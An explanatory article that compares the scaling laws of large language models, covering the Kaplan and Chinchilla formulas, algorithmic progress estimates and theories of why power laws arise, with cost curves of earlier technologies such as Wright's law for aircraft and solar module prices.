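# Have earlier technologies had scaling laws like those of large AI models?

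## What an AI scaling law claims, and how to look for one elsewhere

In artificial intelligence (AI), a scaling law is a stable quantitative relation between how much of a resource is put into a system and how well it performs. The best-known examples concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models improve along a smooth curve as developers make them larger and give them more text and computing power. The curve has been regular enough that many developers and investors rely on it for major spending decisions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

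People who want to judge where AI scaling will lead often look to older technologies, such as aircraft, solar panels, microchips, telescopes or fusion reactors. The comparison helps only if the older technology also improved because people added resources to a largely unchanged design. To check that, we need a fairly exact statement of the AI scaling law.

### Compute, parameters, data and loss

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The data is the text that the model trains on, counted in tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic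 operations that training takes.

Loss measures the model's prediction error, so lower is better. For each token in a test text, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the average of these values over the text, in units called nats. At a loss of 4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 55. At 2 nats, the probability is about 1 in 7. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token correctly with complete certainty, which is impossible because human writing is partly unpredictable.

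### The 2020 result

The usual starting point is the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of whom worked at the AI company OpenAI. They trained a wide variety of Transformers, the network design that most leading models still use. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They estimated compute as six operations per parameter per token, so a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. (The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26, as Bengio and colleagues report.)

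When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a graph is the mark of a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^b, in which each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor. The number b is the exponent, and it expresses how strongly the output responds to the input. For compute the fitted law was

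L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Loss falls as compute rises, so strictly the exponent is −0.050, but researchers usually quote it without the sign. The law assumes a well-chosen model size and enough data. Similar laws held for parameters alone, with an exponent of 0.076, and for data alone, with 0.095. (A later study, known for its model Chinchilla, revised the best balance between parameters and data.)

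With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a cut of only about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute (2^20 = 1,048,576). Bengio and colleagues put the growth of compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years.

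### Power laws and logarithmic returns

A power law is easy to confuse with logarithmic returns, where multiplying the input by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the output. The table starts every quantity at 100 and increases the input.

| Input multiplied by | Loss, power law with exponent 0.05 | Output, power law with exponent 0.5 | Output, logarithmic returns (10 points per tenfold) |
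|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 316 | 110 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 3,162 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1 | 100,000 | 160 |

A power law's exponent matters at least as much as its existence. Both power laws in the table have diminishing returns, meaning each added unit of input achieves less than the one before. But multiplying the input by a million multiplies the output by a thousand when the exponent is 0.5, and only halves the loss when it is 0.05.

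A power law with a small exponent also looks logarithmic over a short range, because x^−b is close to 1 − b·ln(x) when b·ln(x) is small. With an exponent of 0.05 and a starting value of 100, the power law gives 89.1 after a tenfold increase in compute and the logarithmic approximation gives 88.5, a difference that noisy measurements would hide. After a millionfold increase, the power law gives 50 and the approximation gives 31.

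This near-equivalence may explain why people in the industry often speak of logarithms. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a February blog post that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant chiefly training compute, data and the compute a model uses to answer. His claim is considerably looser than the 2020 law because the post gives no unit or procedure for measuring intelligence, both of which exist for loss, and no data for checking the logarithm.

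Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in *AI's Scale* (London Review of Books, 2026) that the word "log" "should give us pause". MacKenzie is right about the arithmetic, because a logarithmic curve of this kind means diminishing returns. If each step of improvement requires ten times the resources of the one before, a developer who spent $10 million on the last step must spend $100 million on the next and $1 billion on the one after.

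Altman would not necessarily disagree. In the same post he claimed that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, in which case the spending could still pay off. The two really differ about value, and the curve cannot settle that because it measures loss. MacKenzie suspects that investors hope small improvements will suddenly produce a dramatic change in quality. Kaplan and colleagues had raised the possibility that a smooth fall in loss might hide such changes, but only as a question to investigate.

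Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero. A more recent definition, in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sets loss equal to this floor plus a part that shrinks as a power of the input. Suppose the floor is 1.7 nats, the rough figure Kaplan and colleagues conjectured. A fall of 3.4% from a loss of 4 nats is then a fall of about 6% in the part that training can still remove. The two percentages differ more as a model's loss approaches the floor.

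### Laws from physics, fitted curves and trends over time

Engineers, AI researchers and economists use the phrase "scaling law" for relations with quite different foundations.

Some relations follow from physics or geometry. Doubling every edge of a cube multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so surface area grows as volume to the power 2/3, an exponent we can find without measuring any cubes. A derived law also comes with stated conditions, so we can work out in advance where it will stop applying.

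The AI laws are curves fitted to data. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, describes how researchers commonly fit them. They assume a formula, usually a power law, and use an optimisation routine to find the constants that best fit the measurements, so the exponent comes from the experiment but the formula is partly the researchers' choice. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules. Physicists later explained that law by the motion of the molecules. The AI laws had no equivalent explanation, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. MacKenzie similarly calls them "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics".

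Trends over time have the date on the horizontal axis. The most famous is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Another, from Altman's post, is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Such a trend can combine the effects of larger inputs, better methods, cheaper components and a growing market, and the graph alone does not separate them. If compute grows fivefold every year and capability grows with the logarithm of compute, capability rises in a straight line over time. Steady improvement in methods, with no increase in compute, could produce the same line.

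The distinction limits what the usual historical comparisons can show. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI up to 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical analogue. The analogue for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The others are antibiotic discovery, Moore's law and DNA sequencing. All four are trends over time. They serve their purpose of illustrating how progress can stop, slow, continue or accelerate, but they do not show how much capability rose with a given increase in resources.

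### Four questions for each technology

Whether an older technology had a scaling law like those of AI depends first on whether the output measured is a capability or a cost. Capability means what a single system can do, such as its range, resolution, playing strength or accuracy, whatever it costs. A cost-performance curve tracks the price of a given unit of performance, either over time or, as in Wright's law, against the total number of units that manufacturers have produced. Altman reports that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That made AI of roughly that level far cheaper to use, but it does not show how good the best model was. Loss is a measure of capability, although only a stand-in for the abilities that users care about.

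We also need to ask whether the design was fixed, meaning that the systems compared use the same method and differ only in the quantity of input. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 at a constant number of parameters, and the loss hardly changed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

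The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Sengupta and colleagues report that some newer variants scale inconsistently and that one, ALBERT, showed a negative trend. An exponent therefore applies to a particular design and not to its successors.

Perfectly fixed designs are rare, even in AI. Kaplan and colleagues had to switch to another optimisation algorithm for their largest models because of memory limits. It would be unreasonable to hold ships or telescopes to a stricter standard, since a larger structure always needs some re-engineering. A change of method would disqualify a case only if it were large enough to account for much of the improvement by itself.

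The exponent and the range over which the relation held also matter. Kaplan and colleagues report a range of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute, six in parameters and just over two in data. A wide range is important because many different curves look straight over a short one, as the figures for a tenfold increase showed.

Exponents allow a rough comparison between technologies. Doubling the input raises output by 41% when the exponent is 0.5 and by 100% when it is 1. The comparison is only rough because the exponent depends on the unit of output. For example, a language model's loss follows a power law in compute, but if researchers reported the same results as the typical probability of the correct token, the relation would no longer be a power law.

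A scaling law also holds only over a limited range. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

Finally, did the relation predict larger systems before anyone built them? With enough freedom to choose the formula, anyone can fit a smooth curve to almost any set of existing machines. A forecast is a much harder test, because the next machine may not fit the curve. It also matters what is being forecast. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that developers can predict a model's loss from the resources spent on training, but not which specific abilities it will have. Commercial success is even harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made technical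 gains consistent with the scaling laws, but the company discontinued it.

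## Large AI models: how much of the gain comes from resources alone

In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the method nearly constant and add compute, parameters and data, so resources account for almost all of the improvement. Companies building new models add resources too, but they also improve the training data, the algorithms, the later stages of training and how models use compute when answering questions. By mid-range estimates, these changes have contributed about as much as the growth in training compute, though these estimates are very uncertain.

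### The Chinchilla formula

Most work on scaling now starts from a formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 Transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with the formula

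L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, the irreducible term, is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It should equal the entropy of the text, meaning its average unpredictability. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

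*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) helped to find a mistake in the original fit. The team, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, did not have access to the original data. They reconstructed 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the same formula again.

| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024), with standard error |
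|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 ± 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 ± 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 ± 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original team averaged the errors over its training runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early and the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

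The refit did not change the practical advice from Hoffmann and colleagues, which was to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Two of their three methods had pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, and the refit brought the third into line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the advice still holds after deliberate changes to the original inputs.

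The constant E is less certain. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers infer it by extending the fitted curve far beyond the largest model. The refit raised E by 0.12 nats, to 1.82. By comparison, the refitted formula puts the loss of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the law its name, only about 0.16 nats above E. A value of 1.82 nats means that even an ideal predictor would typically give the correct token a probability of about 1 in 6. E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates it at about 1.87 for C4, a different collection of web pages.

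Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which became the best-known demonstration of a scaling law. They used the same compute as for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but made the model a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. The refitted formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, an improvement that required no additional compute.

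The formula also shows how strongly loss responds to compute. Compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer who doubles both N and D needs four times as much. If we choose N and D to minimise the loss for a given compute C, both removable terms shrink in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, the exponent is about 0.18. Doubling the compute removes about 12% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 is much smaller because it applies to the whole loss, including the part no model can remove. Anyone comparing AI with another technology needs to know which exponent they are using.

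The formula describes existing models better than it predicts larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the full set of original data well. But when researchers fit it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curvature at high compute budgets, but they had only two comparable large models to check it with.

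### The 1993 learning curves

The idea of a power law that falls towards a floor is much older than language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) came out of work at AT&T Bell Laboratories on programs that recognise handwritten digits. Training one program on the full database could take three weeks, so the researchers wanted to use small training runs to predict which programs were worth the time.

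They assumed that the error on new digits was a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples and a is the floor. The error on the training examples approached the same floor from below, as a − b/l^α. The difference between the two errors is 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and their sum is 2a. The team could therefore estimate the floor and the exponent separately.

They then tried this on a new version of LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits. They used three measurements on smaller training sets to predict that the new version would make less than half as many errors as the old one after training on all 60,000 digits. They then spent the three weeks on the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

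In each prediction, Cortes and colleagues varied only the amount of data, over a much narrower range than later studies. Their method was otherwise much the same. They kept the design fixed, measured small systems, fitted a power law with a floor, and used it to decide whether a large system was worth building. Their exponents, roughly 0.6 to 0.9, were much higher than the 0.37 that the Chinchilla refit gives for data. Their harder tasks had lower exponents than their easier ones.

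### What stays fixed and what developers retune

The experiments behind the Chinchilla law all used the same type of network, training task and source of text. Some other settings had to change with model size or training length. The most important is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training.

Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all of their models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models do best when the schedule lasts about as long as the training run, so the fixed schedule made short runs look worse than they needed to. This contributed to the two groups' different recommendations. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each by about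 3.2 times.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reviews later research that traced the disagreement to other small choices, such as which parameters to count and whether to retune the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) for each model size.

Developers now have rules for much of this retuning. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a family of them called maximal update parametrization. When a developer makes every layer of a network m times wider, these rules divide both the learning rate and the variance of the random starting values by m for the inner layers. This keeps the signals and adjustments inside the large network about the same size as in the small one. The developer can then search for good settings on a small model, which takes less compute to train, and use them on the large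 one. These settings are not guaranteed to be the best for the large model, but larger models do reliably perform better under these rules.

This seems to count as a fixed design. The settings change by a formula that someone worked out once, much as a cook changes the oven time for a larger roast. The retuning lets added resources take effect but supplies little of the gain itself. Comparisons between named models isolate the effect of resources less well. Even Chinchilla differed from Gopher in its optimiser and slightly in how it split text into tokens, and the new optimiser lowered the loss by itself.

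### Better methods and more compute in released models

The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, as the previous section noted. The spending has grown with it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. (Only part of this goes into training, because the company also has to run its models for customers.)

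Over the same years, developers found ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a yearly factor. At 3× per year, a level of performance that required 300 units of compute last year requires 100 this year.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used 231 language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8× gain in efficiency per year. More recent studies use benchmark scores, and their results differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3× per year from the falling prices of openly available models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and has a central estimate of 6× per year.

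The highest of these figures comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The author looked at how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given score has shrunk. The 60× figure is a weighted average over several score levels, using weights the author chose by judgement. In the online discussion, three of those levels come out at 16× to 26×, and one commenter thought even that range might be slightly high.

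Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The estimates he collected ranged from 1.1× to 300× per year. His best guess was 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Loss of 231 language models | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
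| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models, after hardware | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho | Judgement from the literature | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Smallest training run to reach a score | 60× (weighted average) |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. A developer who only has to match an existing model can learn from its answers, so catching up is probably easier than reaching a new level first. The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. This leaves few models that researchers can compare over a long period. Ho reports a criticism of one of his own papers that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than he estimated.

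If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined effect is roughly equivalent to having 15 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 41% of that gain. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, they account for about 59%. Across Ho's whole range, from 2× to 50× a year, their share runs from 30% to 71%. By these estimates, additional compute accounts for the remaining 29% to 70%, which is a large share of the gain but well short of all of it.

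This division assumes that a better method saves the same factor at every scale, which may be wrong. Ho describes an experiment that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the saving would be more than 20,000 times, and most of it would come from two changes, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and data.

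The extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, so the final number deserves little trust. But the pattern is plausible. Some of what researchers measured as many new methods may have been a couple of old methods that became more valuable as compute grew. In that case, the gain would have required both the methods and the resources.

### Better data, and training after the first training

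Ho suspects that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Early language models learned from fairly raw web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

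The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for data quality, because its data term, D, only counts tokens. A carefully written proof and a page of advertising count the same if they are equally long. Better data is a resource in the sense that it can be bought. Ho notes that the data company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion in a year. In the scaling law, however, better data acts more like a change of method, since it alters the constants and perhaps the exponents.

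The formula also leaves out most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Developers use this method in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and software strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, although larger initial training runs still help. The estimates of algorithmic progress do not fully capture post-training because there is little public data on how much compute it takes.

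GPT-5 shows that post-training can make a model better than one trained with more compute. OpenAI released it about six months after GPT-4.5, and it did better on most benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's researchers expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

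### Compute spent on the answer

Many recent models also spend more computing on each question. They write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, or produce several answers and choose among them. This too is a resource, and it has scaling laws of its own. Sengupta and colleagues describe one for repeated attempts. If C is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, then

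log C = a·k^(−b)

where a is negative, so C approaches 100% as k grows. They also cite evidence that a small model with a good search strategy can be cheaper, for the same performance, than a large model that answers directly.

The benefit of making many attempts depends on having some way to recognise the right answer. A thousand attempts are useful for writing a program that must pass a set of tests. They help much less with an essay, because nobody can easily check which attempt is best.

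### From loss to ability

Even within a single scaling experiment, researchers who can predict a model's loss may still not know which skills it has, because the loss is an average over tokens that mostly have little to do with any particular skill. The same drop in loss might come from getting slightly better at common phrases or from learning long division.

When a task has many steps, a model's gradual improvement at each step can also look sudden to someone who measures only how often it completes the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task in about 61% of attempts.

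Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla shows how unevenly a model's behaviour changes as its loss falls. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 1% lower than Gopher's, yet its average MMLU score is 7.6 points higher. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The two models produced about the same amount of toxic language.

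The link between loss and task performance can be even weaker in other kinds of neural network. Sengupta and colleagues report that in graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected items such as the atoms in a molecule, loss improves with more data but task performance fluctuates unpredictably.

Averaging over many benchmarks gives a steadier relationship between compute and capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates it from families of models that developers trained with the same recipe at different sizes, which separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods. In the central estimate, capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units whatever the starting point, much like the logarithmic returns Sam Altman described. Better methods add about 0.3 units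 a year at constant compute. The study's figure of 6× comes from this rate, since six times the compute would add the same amount.

This is probably the closest available evidence for a law linking compute to what models can do, but it is fairly weak. The estimate rests on three families of models, which give very different results. A benchmark scale also has no natural unit, so the logarithm may partly reflect how the researchers built the scale.

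A combined score can also hide large differences. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. In mathematics Astra scores 170, a record at the time, but in software engineering it scores 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. The overall ranking would have misled a company that wanted a model for programming.

### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

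In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reads scaling-law graphs as evidence of very poor returns, though people in the AI industry often present the same graphs as good news.

Ord starts with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, which shows accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam rising with the logarithm of compute. Computer scientists usually take this pattern as a sign that a method is brute force. Ord also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He argues that people in most fields would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and would worry if every further improvement needed another factor of 70.

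He then considers the law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the exponent for compute is 0.05. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. The Chinchilla results look even worse to him, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, so resources have to grow faster than under any power law.

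Ord's arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 20 depends heavily on his definition of accuracy. The curve bends because loss approaches the irreducible term E, which measures how unpredictable human writing is. It seems unreasonable to count that unpredictability against the model. If we define accuracy by the removable part of the loss, the Chinchilla refit gives a power of about 5.6 instead of 20. The returns still diminish steeply, since doubling this kind of accuracy takes 49 times the compute, compared with about a million times under Ord's definition.

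Ord also writes that algorithmic progress only lowers the constant in front of the scaling law, so each further gain remains as hard as before. But in a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers that Ho describes, the Transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. If that result holds at larger scales, at least one change of method has improved the returns to additional compute.

Ord answers part of his own challenge by separating progress over time from progress per unit of resources. Progress over time has been impressive because the early experiments were so small that a big company could still afford to spend thousands of times more. He also accepts that the value of AI might grow much faster than its measured quality. A system that could do half of all human work would justify enormous spending, and profits from each model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran out.

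Ord and the optimists accept the same curves and, like MacKenzie and Altman, differ mainly over what each improvement is worth. Ord adds that humans learn to reason without reading anything like the whole internet, which suggests that a different design could get much more from the same resources.

### Why neural networks follow power laws

Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the power laws. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several rival theories, and the best known of these start from the structure of the data.

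In one geometric theory, the examples a network must learn vary in d independent ways, so they fill a d-dimensional space. A network with N parameters can divide this space into roughly N regions, whose typical width shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the loss scales as a fixed power of that width, it follows a power law in N, with an exponent that shrinks as d grows. For example, halving the width of every square on a flat map takes four times as many squares, while halving the width of every cell in a ten-dimensional space takes 1,024 times as many cells. On this view, language models improve slowly because language varies in many ways.

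Another theory treats prediction as a large collection of separate skills, such as closing a quotation mark or naming the capital of France. A few of these skills are useful constantly, but most are rarely useful. Suppose that the kth most common skill comes up with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), and that larger models learn more skills, starting with the most common. After a model has learned n skills, the remaining ones contribute a loss roughly proportional to n^(−s), which is a power law. This theory also explains why abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. A model may learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that learning one barely changes the total loss.

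Song and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a network divides its neurons, the small units that make up its layers, among tasks. They trained very small networks on simple tasks, such as computing x², and found that the error on a task was inversely proportional to the number of neurons working on it. When a network had two tasks, the ratio of neurons between them stayed constant as the network used more neurons. These findings imply that total loss is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. If the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the number of neurons, loss falls as N^(−1/3), and the exponent of 1/3 is close to the Chinchilla value of 0.34.

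The match is less impressive than it looks because the cube is an assumption about how large networks grow, and a square would have given an exponent of 1/2. The experiments also used toy networks in which each neuron worked on only one task, whereas neurons in practical models often take part in several.

Lavie and colleagues regard the structure of the data as the leading hypothesis for the scaling laws, because natural text and images show power laws of their own. They caution that the exponent can change with how researchers prepare the data and how the network learns, and that even the power-law form may partly result from fitting too narrow a range of formulas. If the data hypothesis is right, the exponent reflects the data a model learns from as well as the model itself, and that data has no obvious counterpart in an aircraft or a microchip.

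## Aircraft and solar panels: why a falling cost is not a rising capability

In 1936, decades before AI laboratories published their scaling laws, the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright published a power law for the cost of building aircraft. He found that the cost of an airframe, the body of an aircraft without its engines, fell in a regular way as manufacturers built more of them. Economists and engineers now call this Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve, and they have fitted it to products as different as chemicals, beer and solar panels.

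### Wright's law

In symbols, the law is

y = B·x^(−w)

where y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production (the number of units built so far), B is the cost of the first unit and w is the exponent. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−w).

Early studies, including Wright's, suggested a learning rate of about 20%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, suspect that this figure came from a biased choice of examples, but it became a rule of thumb. *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND study of how reliable the curves are, gives it two names, the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". The names describe nearly the same curve, since an exponent of minus one third multiplies the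 cost by 0.79 at each doubling.

Suppose the 100th airframe takes 10,000 hours of labour. At a learning rate of 20%, the 200th takes 8,000 hours and the 400th takes 6,400. The thousandth airframe, about ten doublings after the first, takes about 11% of the labour the first did. *Learning Curve Theory as Applied to Production Costs* (1956) describes how the aircraft industry used the curve to estimate costs and forecast how much labour it would need.

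Basnet and Magee (2016) point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* that Wright considered only improvements in how a fixed design is manufactured. His airframes resemble the models in an AI scaling experiment in having a fixed design. But the thousandth aircraft of a fixed design flies no faster or further than the first. Nor does its lower cost come from putting more of some resource into it, since cumulative production counts the other aircraft the manufacturer has already built. The same applies to Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

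### Solar modules: a hundredfold fall in cost and a doubling of efficiency

Solar power probably has the best-known experience curve. Buyers compare solar modules, which are panels of connected cells, by their price per watt of output in full sunlight. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* gives a learning rate of about 20%. Lafond and colleagues estimate 23% from 41 years of data and find that the price fell by about 11% a year. At that rate, the price would fall by about 99% over 40 years, which agrees with the fall in module costs since 1980 reported in Greentech Media's *Why PV costs have fallen so far and will fall further*.

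The usual measure of a solar panel's capability is its efficiency, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity. Commercial panels converted roughly 8% to 10% around 1980 and convert a little over 20% today. The power from a square metre of panel little more than doubled while the cost of a watt fell about a hundredfold. Efficiency could never have kept up with the fall in cost, because even a panel that converted all the sunlight would be only 10 to 12 times as efficient as one from 1980.

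The gain in efficiency did help to lower the cost per watt, because a more efficient module produces more watts from the same area of glass and silicon. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik wrote an equation for the cost of a module in terms of variables such as its efficiency and the price of silicon, and calculated how much of the fall came from the change in each variable. Efficiency was the largest single factor, but it accounted for only 24% of the reduction between 1980 and 2012, according to Greentech Media.

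Solar modules also changed in design while their cost fell. In the two decades after 1980, much of the saving came from higher efficiency and lower material use, both driven mostly by research and development. MIT News adds that government policies to expand the market were critical. A solar experience curve therefore reflects the effects of research, redesign, cheaper materials and larger factories, whereas Wright's curve for airframes came from one design and better ways of building it. Both curves have the same formula, so we cannot tell from a curve's shape whether the design stayed fixed.

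### A test on 62 technologies

Researchers have proposed several competing formulas for how costs fall, but for a long time nobody had compared them rigorously. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did so in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using data on 62 technologies grouped as chemicals, hardware, energy and other products. They included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken figures for both production and cost, and used prices where they could not find costs. The longest series covered 39 years.

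| Formula | What cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | About as well as Wright |
| Moore, generalised | The date | Nearly as well, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and earlier production, as separate terms | Worse over long periods |
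| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Fitted past data well but forecast erratically |

"Moore" here means any exponential fall in cost over time, an extension of Moore's law for microchips.

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They dropped Nordhaus's formula because its errors were large. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

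These five formulas performed surprisingly alike. Each started with a sizeable error, which grew at a similar rate for all five as the forecasts reached further ahead. On the scale the researchers used, the square root of the logarithmic error, the growth was about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

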